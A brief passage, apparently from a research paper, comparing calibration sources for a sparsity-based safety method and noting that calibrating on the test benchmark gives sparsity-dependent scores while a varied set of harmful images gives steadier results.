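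The source of the calibration samples also mattered. Calibrating on the benchmark later used for testing gave high safety scores on that benchmark, but the results depended heavily on sparsity. Calibrating on the more varied set of harmful images gave steadier results.
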